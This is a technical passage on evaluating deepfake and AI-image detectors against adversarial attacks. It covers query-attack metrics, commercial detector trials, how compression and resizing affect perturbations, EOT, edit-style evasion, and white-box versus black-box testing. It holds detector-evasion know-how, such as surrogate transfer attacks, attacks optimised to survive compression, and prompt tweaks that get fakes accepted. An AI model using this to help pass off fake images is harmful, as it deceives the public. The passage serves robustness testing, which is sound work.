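These results are less impressive next to the first row, where a single FGSM step computed on one surrogate, with no queries, beat SimBA on all four detectors and came close to the best query attacks on EfficientNet. The detectors were evidently easy to fool at 16/255, and without a random-noise control it is hard to tell how much the surrogate contributed. Three of the query attacks also get so close to 100% with 1,000 queries that we can't tell which is best, so results at 50 or 100 queries would be more useful.

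*TIGA* also ran the attacked images through detectors that the attacker had never queried. Before the attack, two of these, Effort and PGC, accepted 22.1% and 4.3% of the fake faces as real. After a Square Attack on the DeiT detector, they accepted only 0.7% and 0.9%, but a third detector went from accepting 77.9% to accepting all of them. An operator who runs a second detector and keeps its outputs private could therefore catch some fakes that a query attack gets past the first, but this depends heavily on the choice of second detector.

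### Reporting queries

Many studies report the average number of queries over successful attacks only, so an attack can get a better average by failing on difficult files. Suppose two attacks can each use up to 1,000 queries per file on the same seven fakes.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used on each fake | 20, 30, 60, then four failures | 20, 30, 60, 200, 400, 900, then one failure |
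| Average over successes | 37 | 268 |
| Median with failures counted | More than 1,000 | 200 |
| Success within 100 queries | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Attack B matches A on every fake that A gets through and succeeds on three more, yet its average looks seven times worse. Counting each failure as "more than the limit" before taking the median removes the problem. Reporting success at several query limits, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, is better still because readers can look up the limit that applies to their service.

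The success rate after one query is worth reporting because it shows how often the attack works without feedback from the classifier. When Suya and colleagues ran the Square Attack on an ordinary image classifier, the first query fooled it on about 35% of images. Only the successes beyond that 35% can be due to the classifier's responses.

A report also has to state whether the attacker used surrogate models. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks in a setting where the attacker had four surrogates. The plain Square Attack did not use them and needed 2,317 queries on average. A published attack that did use them needed 1,242. Suya and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They attacked the surrogates first, submitted the resulting images, and ran the Square Attack only on those that failed. This took 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image. The published attack had looked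 better than the plain Square Attack only because it had access to the surrogates.

Even the average of 117 queries can mislead. If 95% of the images had passed at the first query and the other 5% had needed the usual 2,317, the average would also be about 117, though no image would have needed close to 117 queries. An operator who cut users off after 100 queries would then stop one image in 20 rather than most of them.

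Attackers can also use queries to train a copy of the target and then attack the copy as often as they like. Training the copy can take many queries, but the attacker only has to do it once. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needed at least four million queries to copy a classifier of very small images. A report should list these queries separately from those used on each file.

Suya and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's computing time as well as the number of queries it uses. Among decision-based attacks, they found that BayesOpt did best when queries were scarce, while RayS did much better in the same computing time. Someone paying for each query or trying not to attract attention would choose BayesOpt, and someone with the detector running in a sealed program on their own computer would choose RayS.

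### Uploading new fakes until one passes

The average of ten uploads for Carlini and Farid's hoaxer, who keeps trying new portraits, assumes that the detector catches each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that upload number k is the first to pass is then

0.9ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.1

If each upload independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker needs 10 uploads on average to get a fake through. About half of attackers succeed within seven uploads, but a 90% chance of success takes 22. If the service closes an account after three flagged uploads, an attacker has about a 27% chance per account of getting a fake through first.

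The calculation assumes that the outcome of each upload is independent of the others, which a 90% detection rate doesn't establish. If a detector catches every image from nine prompts out of ten and misses every image from the tenth, its overall rate is 90%, but someone who keeps reusing one prompt will succeed either on the first upload or never. Someone who picks a new prompt each time will still need ten uploads on average, and someone who has found a prompt the detector misses will need only one.

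Prompt wording can affect whether a detector flags an image. In an example from *Fooling the Watchers* (2025), a detector flagged the image that a generator produced for "A singer on the stage". Adding "blur, dazzle" to the prompt changed the image's brightness, and the detector accepted it. The attacker could see scores, so each upload also helped the attacker choose the next prompt. An attacker who learns this way should need fewer uploads than the formula predicts.

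The choice of generator matters even more. Of the unaltered faces in *TIGA*'s tests, PGC accepted 4.3% and another detector, DIRE, accepted 90.6%. If the uploads were independent, an attacker would need an average of 23 attempts to get a face past PGC and 1.1 to get one past DIRE. Neither detector had trained on images from that generator, so a detection rate measured on other generators could have been badly misleading.

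A tester can check independence by generating, say, 20 images from each of 100 prompts. If the detector catches 90% overall and the results are independent, it should catch all 20 images for about 12 of the prompts, since 0.9²⁰ is about 12%. If it catches all 20 for 50 prompts and misses many images from a few others, the average of ten uploads doesn't describe what a typical attacker would experience. The tester should then report how many uploads each prompt needed to get an image past the detector, and include the prompts for which no image did.

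### RAID's trial of two commercial detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues tested Sightengine, a commercial detector, on a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread on social media in 2023. Sightengine rated the original picture fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation computed on Corvi's detector, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence.

They also ran a small trial on Sightengine and a second commercial service, HIVE. They submitted 50 generated images, attacked versions of the same images, and 50 real photographs, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as "fake".

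| | Sightengine | HIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered fakes caught | 33 of 50 (66%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Attacked fakes caught | 0 of 50 (0%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Real photographs accepted | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

These were transfer attacks, made with perturbations from RAID's seven surrogates and without using either service's answers. Someone with an ordinary account could take the 22 attacked fakes that HIVE still caught and keep altering them with the help of queries, as in Suya and colleagues' combined attack. The trial therefore doesn't show how well either service would withstand repeated queries.

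Eddoubi and colleagues call the results preliminary because of the small sample, and it is easy to work out how much 50 images can establish. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of catching none of 50 fakes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 7.1%

Sightengine's true detection rate on such images could therefore be as high as about 7%. That is still far below its rate on the unaltered fakes, of which it detected 33 of 50 (66%, with an interval of about 51% to 79%).

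HIVE's fall from 60% to 44% is harder to interpret. The 95% intervals overlap (roughly 45% to 74% before the attack and 30% to 59% after it), but both rates come from the same 50 images, so the right comparison is a paired test, which looks only at images whose verdict changed. If the attack had no effect, a change from "fake" to "real" would be as likely as the reverse. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

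HIVE caught eight fewer fakes after the attack, but different combinations of changes could produce that total.

| Newly missed | Newly caught | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 13 | 5 | 0.096 |

The published totals don't show which row applies. HIVE's fall is significant at the usual 5% level if the attack led it to catch at most two fakes that it had previously missed, but not if it caught more. Publishing the 50 pairs of verdicts would show how many there were. Sightengine's totals are sufficient because it caught none of the attacked fakes. All 33 changes therefore went the same way, and the p-value is far below one in a million.

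The rates of 66% and 60% on unaltered fakes aren't general ratings of the two products. RAID's images are 256-by-256-pixel crops, and a service may do better on the larger images its customers normally upload.

### Thresholds and versions in closed services

The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold, and a service's customers may choose another. The choice may matter little for HIVE. Its average score on the unaltered fakes was 0.59 and it caught 60% of them. After the attack, its average score was 0.45 and it caught 44%. Averages this close to the detection rates suggest that most scores were near 0 or 1. If so, moderate changes to the threshold would change few verdicts, but confirming this would require the individual scores.

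A tester who doesn't know the service's threshold can report results at several thresholds, each with its false positive rate on authentic photographs. Fifty photographs are too few for this, because even if the detector accepts all 50, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.1%, by the same calculation as before. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the detector would have to accept 367 photographs without a mistake.

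A closed service can also change between tests, because the operator may replace the model, alter how it prepares uploads or adjust the scores without telling anyone. If a tester submitted the unaltered fakes in March and the attacked ones in June, an update in between could look like the effect of the attack, or hide it. Submitting both versions of each image close together, in random order, avoids this. Resubmitting a fixed set of unaltered files at the beginning and end of the test also helps, since a shift in their scores would reveal an unannounced change.

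Detector updates disrupt query attacks more, because each step relies on earlier answers. An update halfway through can make a promising direction useless, and the attack then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. The tester should record the date, the version if the service gives one, and every raw answer. Eddoubi and colleagues give no date, version or perturbation budget for their commercial trial, so nobody could repeat it exactly or tell whether a different result came from a better detector.

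## How saving, compressing and resizing files changes the result

Attack code usually modifies an array of decimal numbers in memory, but a detector on a platform scores an uploaded file. The attacker has to save the image, the platform may shrink and recompress it, and the detector's software then crops or resizes it to fit the network. Any of these steps can weaken the attack, and most can also weaken the detector.

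| Step | Effect on the perturbation | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | Erases changes of less than half a step | Almost none |
| Saving as PNG | None beyond the rounding | None |
| Saving as JPEG | Removes much of the finest pattern | Can erase the generator's traces or add misleading ones |
| Shrinking | Blends neighbouring changes together | Smooths away pixel-level traces |
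| Cropping | Cuts off part of it and shifts the rest | Leaves less of the image to judge |
| The detector's own preprocessing | Any of the above | Little, if training used the same steps |

### Rounding to whole values

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the fake starts out as such a file, saving the attacker's altered version rounds away any change smaller than 0.5.

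Saving as PNG rounds pixel values to whole steps, which erased Carlini and Farid's smallest perturbations. Their ℓ2 distance of 0.02 is 5.1 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. That is enough to move at most 104 of the image's 150,528 values by the half step needed to change how they round, so nearly every value returns to its original. The 50% detection rate at that distance applies to the unrounded arrays, which nobody could upload, so a tester who scored only those arrays would have overstated the threat.

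PNG reproduces every stored value exactly, so the format itself does no damage. Carlini and Farid report that images from their bit-flipping attack still fooled the detector after being saved as PNG or even JPEG.

Rounding matters much less at larger budgets. At 8/255, it shifts a value by at most a sixteenth of the budget. Eddoubi and colleagues ran the nine detectors not used in the attack on the RAID images, both as raw arrays and as PNG files. The AUC never differed by more than 0.01 between the two formats. A tester can avoid the problem at any budget by saving each attacked image, reloading it and scoring the reloaded copy.

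### What JPEG removes

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size set for that pattern. At quality 75, the steps for brightness are usually about 5 to 8 for the broadest patterns and about 50 for the finest.

Suppose an attack raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel in a block by 8, with no regular arrangement. The strength of each pattern typically changes by about 8 too. This is at least a full rounding step for the broadest patterns, so much of the change survives. The finest patterns round to zero if their strength is below 25, so the change vanishes wherever the image had little fine detail. More of the perturbation survives if the attack has a larger budget.

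Eddoubi and colleagues processed their leave-one-out images before scoring them. When they shrank or cropped an image to 64 by 64 pixels, they then enlarged it to its original size. The table gives the attack success rates at 16/255, measured as the percentage fall in AUC.

| Target | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Random mirror flip | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | Random 64 × 64 crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
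| Chen (CLIP) | 97.6 | 55.3 | 94.1 | 4.4 | 22.7 |
| Koutlis | 94.3 | 67.2 | 91.2 | 52.5 | 42.6 |
| Ojha | 86.5 | 45.2 | 78.6 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Corvi | 87.0 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 43.7 |
| Wang | 73.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 27.4 | 35.2 |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 78.2 | 73.9 | 78.0 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Cavia | 54.7 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |

JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate by 27 to 42 percentage points on the three CLIP-based detectors and by less than 5 on the other four. A tester who tried only one detector could therefore conclude that compression is a useful defence (Chen's CLIP detector) or that it does nothing (Wang's). Larger perturbation budgets mostly raised the success rate after JPEG. On Chen's CLIP detector, it rose from 29.1% at 8/255 to 69.1% at 32/255, but on Chen's ConvNeXt it fell from 73.9% at 16/255 to 59.0% at 32/255.

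The detector's own cropping also affects RAID. Four of the seven detectors crop each 256-by-256 image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, which removes 23% of the perturbed area.

### Why the unattacked images need processing too

All the success rates in this table compare attacked, processed images with clean, unprocessed ones, so they include any damage from the processing as well as damage from the attack.

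If cropping alone reduced these seven detectors to guessing, the formula would give success rates of about 32% to 49% even without an attack. Most of the crop results are no higher than this, so they could come largely from the loss of image content. The 72.8% for Wang's detector after JPEG is harder to explain by processing alone, because it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.27 and the original version of this detector worked well on compressed images. Scoring the unattacked images after the same processing would settle both cases.

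### Simulated social media uploads

Mavali and colleagues did include that control. They tested four detectors, one from Ojha, one from Corvi and two from Chen, all trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their 1,500 test images were half real and half fake. The fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and Chameleon, a collection of high-resolution generated images that people had mistaken for photographs.

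The attacker had no access to the target's parameters and could change each value by at most 8/255. Two of the five attacks used PGD, one against a single other detector and one against all three other detectors together. The third, Diverse Input, added random resizing to the three-detector attack, usually rescaling the image by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 at each step. The last two were a universal pattern for use on any image and a query attack limited to 500 queries.

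The settings used to imitate social media come from earlier work by Xu and colleagues on how platforms degrade images. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG at quality 50. Heavy processing combines blur, shrinking to half size, JPEG at quality 20 and random noise with a typical size of about 25/255, three times the attack's budget. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four detectors and three sets of images.

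| Images | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PGD on one detector | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PGD on three detectors | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Diverse Input | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Universal pattern | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Queries | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Medium processing undid much of the ordinary three-detector attack but very little of Diverse Input, which differs only in its random resizing. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the resizing helped the attack withstand later changes. This added resistance made the perturbation more noticeable at the same budget, with an average SSIM of 0.87 compared with 0.92.

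Heavy processing alone reduced the average AUC of Chen's ConvNeXt detector from 0.86 to 0.47, although the paper describes the detectors as generally robust to processing when there is no attack.

On the GPT-4o set, Ojha's detector had an AUC of 0.74 after the query attack. Medium processing raised this to 0.91, close to the 0.98 for unattacked images, but heavy processing lowered it to 0.70, while the unattacked images stayed at 0.97. This is odd because heavier processing shouldn't bring back the effect of an attack that milder processing had nearly removed. It may have happened because the attacked and unattacked images had different sizes when the processing began. The control should start from the same resized image as the attack. Until somebody repeats the test that way, the results for medium processing are the better evidence.

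Mavali and colleagues also tried Diverse Input on the commercial detector HIVE, using about 100 images from each of two sets. At 8/255, the share of fakes it detected fell from 96% to 84%, while the share of photographs it classified as real fell from 99% to 52%. This is the opposite of Carlini and Farid's finding that photographs are harder to attack. In the RAID trial, which used small crops, HIVE had detected only 60% of the unaltered fakes. Cropping may explain part of the gap between 60% and 96%, but the generators also differed.

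### A defence built on a sturdier backbone

As a defence, Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP backbone in Ojha's detector with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned so that a slightly perturbed image produces nearly the same internal features as the original. RobustCLIP comes in two versions, one for perturbations of up to 2/255 and one for up to 4/255. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three sets of images, with Diverse Input at 8/255.

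| Backbone | Not attacked | Attacked | Attacked, medium | Attacked, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The improvement is large, and performance on unattacked images falls only modestly on average. But the loss is mainly on the most realistic fakes. With the 4/255 version, the AUC on unattacked Chameleon images fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

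The test reused the earlier attacks, which were designed for the ordinary detectors. It did not include an adaptive attack computed on RobustCLIP itself, which is public.

### Attacking through the processing

An attacker who expects processing can plan for it. Expectation over transformations (EOT) looks for the perturbation that gives the lowest average score across many processed versions of the image:

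minimise the average of f(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t, with every change at most ε

Neekhara's group used this method for unknown face crops, and Hussain's group used it in one of their query attacks on video. It can also account for compression by using a smooth approximation of JPEG.

For example, suppose a detector gives log-odds of 2 that a fake image is fake, and the attacker can add only one of two patterns. A fine pattern lowers the log-odds by 5 on the original image but only by 0.5 after JPEG compression. A broad pattern lowers them by 3 in both cases. An attacker who ignores processing picks the fine pattern, and the detector catches the compressed file at log-odds of 1.5. If half of all uploads are compressed, the average fall is 2.75 for the fine pattern and 3 for the broad one, so an attacker using EOT picks the broad pattern. This lowers the log-odds to −1, and the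 file gets past the detector whether or not it is compressed.

A test with fixed perturbations can understate the threat. RAID's attack did not account for later processing, so the fall from 97.6% to 55.3% after JPEG compression applies only to those files. An attacker who had planned for JPEG might have seen a smaller drop.

In the Diverse Input results, mild random resizing made the images transfer better to unseen detectors even without later processing, lowering the average AUC from 0.14 to 0.02. Eddoubi and colleagues expect optimising over transformations to reduce transfer, which might still happen when the attack is optimised for strong compression. A tester who uses EOT should hold back some processing settings for the final test, because a real attacker can only guess what a platform does.

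### Attacks that look like ordinary editing

Attackers can use image processing to evade a detector. In *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) hid fake faces from detectors by adjusting brightness, blur and noise. They chose these edits because each reduces a known difference between generated images and photographs. For example, some generators rarely produce very bright or very dark areas, and some leave too much fine detail.

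The attack varies the brightness change smoothly across the image and the strength of the blur from pixel to pixel. It tunes these edits until a surrogate detector's internal features have much the same distribution for a batch of fakes as for a batch of photographs. This is meant to fool other detectors too, on the assumption that they recognise photographs by similar features.

Hou and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compute edits to the brightness, blur and noise of fake faces from ProGAN. The edits got 73% of the fakes past an EfficientNet, 78% past a DenseNet and 51% past a MobileNet, while PGD at 8/255 got 13%, 20% and 10% past the same networks. The edits succeeded only 11% and 19% of the time against two detectors that examine an image's frequencies, but still did better than PGD. Without the noise, the edits fooled the first three networks 31% to 43% of the time.

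These comparisons don't control for how much each attack changes the image. A brightness adjustment can change pixel values across a whole region by far more than 8/255, and Hou and colleagues compared image quality with BRISQUE, which scores an image without comparing it to the original. Some of the advantage over PGD may therefore come from changing the image more.

An attacker might slightly brighten and blur a portrait, but so might someone improving a holiday photo. To compare the effects of attacks and ordinary edits, a tester can apply random brightness and blur changes to the same fakes, at the same strength as the attack. If the random edits fool the detector nearly as often, the detector is vulnerable to ordinary editing and the attacker's optimisation adds little. Hou and colleagues did not test their images after compression or resizing. Smooth brightness changes should survive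 both better than fine noise does, but this needs to be tested.

### The four conditions

A test should score the same images in four conditions: clean and unprocessed, clean and processed, attacked and unprocessed, and attacked and processed. Two cases from Mavali and colleagues show how much the clean, processed images can affect how the results are interpreted. Both use the ordinary three-detector attack, and the figures are AUCs.

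| Condition | Chen (CLIP), GPT-4o set, medium processing | Chen (ConvNeXt), Stable Diffusion set, heavy processing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, unprocessed | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Clean, processed | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Attacked, unprocessed | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Attacked, processed | 0.32 | 0.50 |

After processing, the attack on the CLIP detector has a success rate of 67% measured against the clean, unprocessed images and 54% measured against the clean, processed images, so the attack still does real damage. For the ConvNeXt detector, the same change of baseline lowers the success rate from 49% to −25%. The negative rate means that processing alone did more harm than processing and the attack together, although a mismatch in image sizes may have affected this case too.

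Tests on processed files should include real photographs as well as fakes, and for a deployed detector they should report error rates at a fixed threshold. If compression lowers every score by 0.2, the AUC doesn't change, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every fake that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7. The operator could catch those fakes by setting the threshold with photographs compressed the same way as the uploads.

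## Judging a detector from white-box and black-box results together

Running both kinds of attack on properly saved and processed files gives a tester two success rates for the same detector. The rates apply to different attackers, so their average means little. Looking at which rate is high is more useful, if both tests used the same files, budget and definition of success.

### The four combinations

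| White-box attack | Black-box attack | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Hiding the parameters doesn't protect the detector |
| Succeeds | Fails | The detector is safe only while its parameters stay secret and attackers lack a close surrogate |
| Fails | Succeeds | The white-box test is probably faulty |
| Fails | Fails | The detector may be robust to changes of this kind and size |

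If both the white-box and black-box attacks succeed, more white-box testing can only show how little an attacker needs to change the input. The operator has to improve the detector or rely on it less.

When white-box attacks succeed but black-box attacks fail, a tester can easily mistake the detector for a robust one, because the black-box result depends partly on which surrogates the tester had. The retrained Wang detector belongs in the second row if the tester's only surrogate is Chen's ConvNeXt, and in the first row if the tester also has Corvi's detector.

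*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) calls the third combination "hardness inversion". It is one of the signs of a weak test listed earlier, and suggests that the white-box attack got stuck, for instance on obfuscated gradients. The tester should first check that both attacks had the same limits. If a visible blur succeeds where a white-box attack limited to 2/255 fails, that is not evidence of a fault. If the limits match, the tester can restart the white-box attack from the files on which the black-box attack succeeded.

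Detectors built on DINOv2 come closest to the fourth combination, though not very close. In tests by Musso and colleagues, the white-box attack fooled such a detector on 62% of images and reduced its AUC from 0.83 to 0.32. They think it is relatively resistant because DINOv2's training leaves fewer sharp gradients to exploit. But their attack ran for only 14 steps, and white-box attacks often need 100 or more to converge. A longer attack with restarts would show how much of the resistance came from stopping early.

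### What secrecy is worth

An employee, a contractor or an intruder can copy the file that holds a detector's parameters. In cryptography, designers assume that the attacker knows everything except a short key, which the owner can replace after a leak. A leaked detector is harder to repair. Musso and colleagues fooled a CLIP-based detector every time with a substitute classifier they had trained themselves, so if an operator retrains only the small classifier on top of a public backbone, attacks on the old version will probably still work.

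White-box results also stay valid longer. A black-box result can become outdated when an unrelated research group publishes a similar detector, because attackers then have a better surrogate. A well-run white-box test already covers that possibility because it attacks the target itself, and no surrogate can be a closer match. Anyone proposing a defence therefore needs a white-box result.

However, most attackers don't have the detector's parameters. Eddoubi and colleagues note that deployed detectors are typically proprietary or accessible only through an interface that hides their workings. White-box results also do little to distinguish undefended detectors from one another. At 16/255, white-box attacks reduced the AUC of all seven RAID detectors to 0.05 or less, so a buyer could hardly choose between them from those results. The leave-one-out attacks left a wider range of AUCs, from 0.02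 to 0.36.

When a detector uses a public backbone, its operator can keep only the classifier secret. Musso and colleagues compared several ways of attacking such a detector. The simplest changes the image so that its features, the numbers the backbone computes from it, move away from their original values. Because the attacker doesn't know which direction leads toward the classifier's "real" label, much of that movement doesn't help the attack.

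Their own attack first learns that direction by training two small layers that place the features of fake images near an encoding of the sentence "this image is fake", and those of real images near "this image is real". PGD then moves an image's features from the correct sentence towards the wrong one. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors at 8/255.

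| What the attacker uses besides the public backbone | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| One trained layer for image features | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Trained layers for image features and sentences | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The detector's own classifier (white-box) | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Keeping the classifier secret therefore gives some protection against an attacker who has only the backbone, but almost none against one who also has some labelled photographs and generated images, which are easy to collect. An operator who wants more protection from secrecy could also fine-tune the backbone so that it differs from the public copy. The tester would then need to measure how well attacks on the public copy transfer to the fine-tuned one.

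### When the forger already has the detector's main component

The reconstruction-based detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked in August 2026 are an extreme case because they rely mostly on an image generator's autoencoder. The three detectors differ in how they use the reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it. AEROBLADE uses the error itself, measured with LPIPS. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the image to give fine detail more weight. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs. All three can use several autoencoders and keep the smallest error.

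To hide a fake from these detectors, an attacker has to make it harder to reconstruct. Demchenko and colleagues tried two ways, both with 20 steps of PGD. One pushes the image's compact code as far as possible from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its reconstruction. They tested 300 fakes from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 against 100 photographs.

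All three detectors generally fell to an AUC of 0.5 or less at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RDD was the most robust and AEROBLADE the least. The direct attack was stronger than the attack on the compact code but also more visible, changing the image by an LPIPS of about 0.38 at 3/255, compared with 0.24. The samples are small, and if each generator supplied 100 fakes, an AUC of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. That is too wide to separate detectors with similar results, but it doesn't change the main finding.

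Perturbations computed on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also transferred to detectors that used one of the other two autoencoders, or all three together. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression weakened them more than it weakened the attack.

This is why Demchenko and colleagues consider the labels "white-box" and "black-box" unsuitable here. The defender does best with the autoencoder that produced the fake, but if the generator is open, the forger also has that autoencoder and can compute the attack on it. If the defender leaves it out, the detector may miss the fake even without an attack. If another autoencoder still catches the fake, the perturbation may transfer to that autoencoder.

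The argument is weaker for closed generators, whose users never receive the autoencoder. Midjourney is closed, but detectors can identify its images well using the public autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, so a forger can attack that autoencoder instead. The defender can also keep some components secret. An attack that used a plain pixel difference in place of LPIPS was considerably weaker, and it failed against HFI and RDD when those detectors relied on the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder alone. A tester should therefore state which components the attacker knew, because "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify them.

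### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Several industry and academic researchers doubt that these tests describe real threats. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about, apparently in the study that NIST's taxonomy cites. The detector was unsure about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, and most were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest used evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

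They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers measure cost badly. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

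This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it can't show that gradient attacks are rare. An incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed, and nobody has a reason to investigate when a faint perturbation gets a fake accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients even though nobody can yet prove it. Their cases also come from phishing and spam, so they provide little evidence of how often people attack image detectors.

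Another reply, from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), is that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. This would be much the same strategy as a gradient attack, but with a less efficient search. The paper assumes this similarity without testing it.

The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't query those detectors, and the measurements the detectors use depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. Someone faking an image can change almost any pixel without affecting the others, and can often download the detector's backbone. Gradient attacks are therefore more practical against image detectors, although recompressing the image or using a new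 prompt may still be easier. A tester should try the easier methods first, and report a gradient attack as a limit on what an attacker could achieve, not as a forecast of what attackers will do.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to the perturbation budget itself. They looked for a real system in which an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They classify attackers by which inputs an attacker is free to submit. The last column applies their categories to forensic detectors.

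| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Forensic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can see | None that strictly requires it | A copy of a published picture that viewers can compare with the original |
| Any change that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match | A fake of one politician in one particular scene |
| Any file with the required content | Spam | Any convincing picture of a flooded city |
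| Any file that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that fools both a camera and guards | A portrait of nobody in particular |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone | Rare, because people have to believe the file |

People don't expect a social media picture to be a clean original, so an attacker doesn't have to hide the perturbation. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) therefore confines it to a band at the top or bottom of the picture, like the caption on a meme, and optimises it to survive resizing, compression and screenshots.

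Carlini and Farid agree that real forgers aren't limited to faint perturbations. They still defend tests with that limit, because a detector that fails them will probably also fail against attackers without it.

This reply justifies taking a failure seriously, but not improving a detector only against small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car's classifier isn't obviously better if it resists tiny changes to stop signs but misses more of the ordinary ones, especially since a vandal can knock a sign over. The RobustCLIP defence involves this trade-off, because it lost accuracy mainly on the most realistic unaltered fakes, which a forger could post without any attack.

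### Turning two rates into one estimate

An operator who has to choose a detector may need a single number. Suppose that an attack gets 98% of fakes past a detector when the attacker has the parameters or a close surrogate, and 35% otherwise. If q is the chance that the attacker has one of these, the overall success rate is

q × 98% + (1 − q) × 35%

With q at 30%, this gives 29.4% + 24.5%, or about 54%.

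| Chance of parameters or a close surrogate | Overall attack success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% |

The two success rates come from tests, but q is mostly guesswork. Operators may not know that their detector's parameters have leaked, and they can't tell which public detector is a close surrogate until somebody tries it. q also has to be a share of attacked files, not of attackers, because some attackers submit far more files than others. If 10% of attackers have the parameters and submit half of all the attacked files, q is 50%.

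Attackers also share tools, so if one person publishes a leaked copy of the detector, or a program built with it, everyone's success rate can rise to 98% at once. The operator might then see a 35% success rate for two years and 98% afterwards, but never the 54% average. The average is good enough for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to prepare for.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, because it is easier to judge whether q is above or below a threshold than to estimate it exactly. An operator who can tolerate a 50% success rate needs q to be below (50 − 35)/(98 − 35), or about 24%.

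The same approach works for comparing two detectors. Suppose a second detector has rates of 70% when the attacker has the parameters or a close surrogate and 50% otherwise. The first detector is better if q is below about 35%, and the second is better above that. If the operator's plausible range for q is 5% to 20%, the first detector is better across the whole range. If the range is 20% to 60%, the choice depends on q, and the tester could look for closer surrogates before anyone decides.

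### What the two results reveal about a defence

Adversarial training means training the detector on attacked images and recomputing the attacks as the detector changes. Carlini and Farid doubted that it would be enough for forensic detectors, because it offers only limited robustness in ordinary image classification, which they considered an easier task. Withstanding old attack files is a black-box result, and it may only mean that the retrained detector is now less similar to the surrogates. To find out whether the detector has become harder to fool, the tester has to compute a new attack on it.

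Randomised smoothing is unusual because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator adds strong random noise to many copies of the image and takes the majority verdict. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), which Carlini and Farid cite, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

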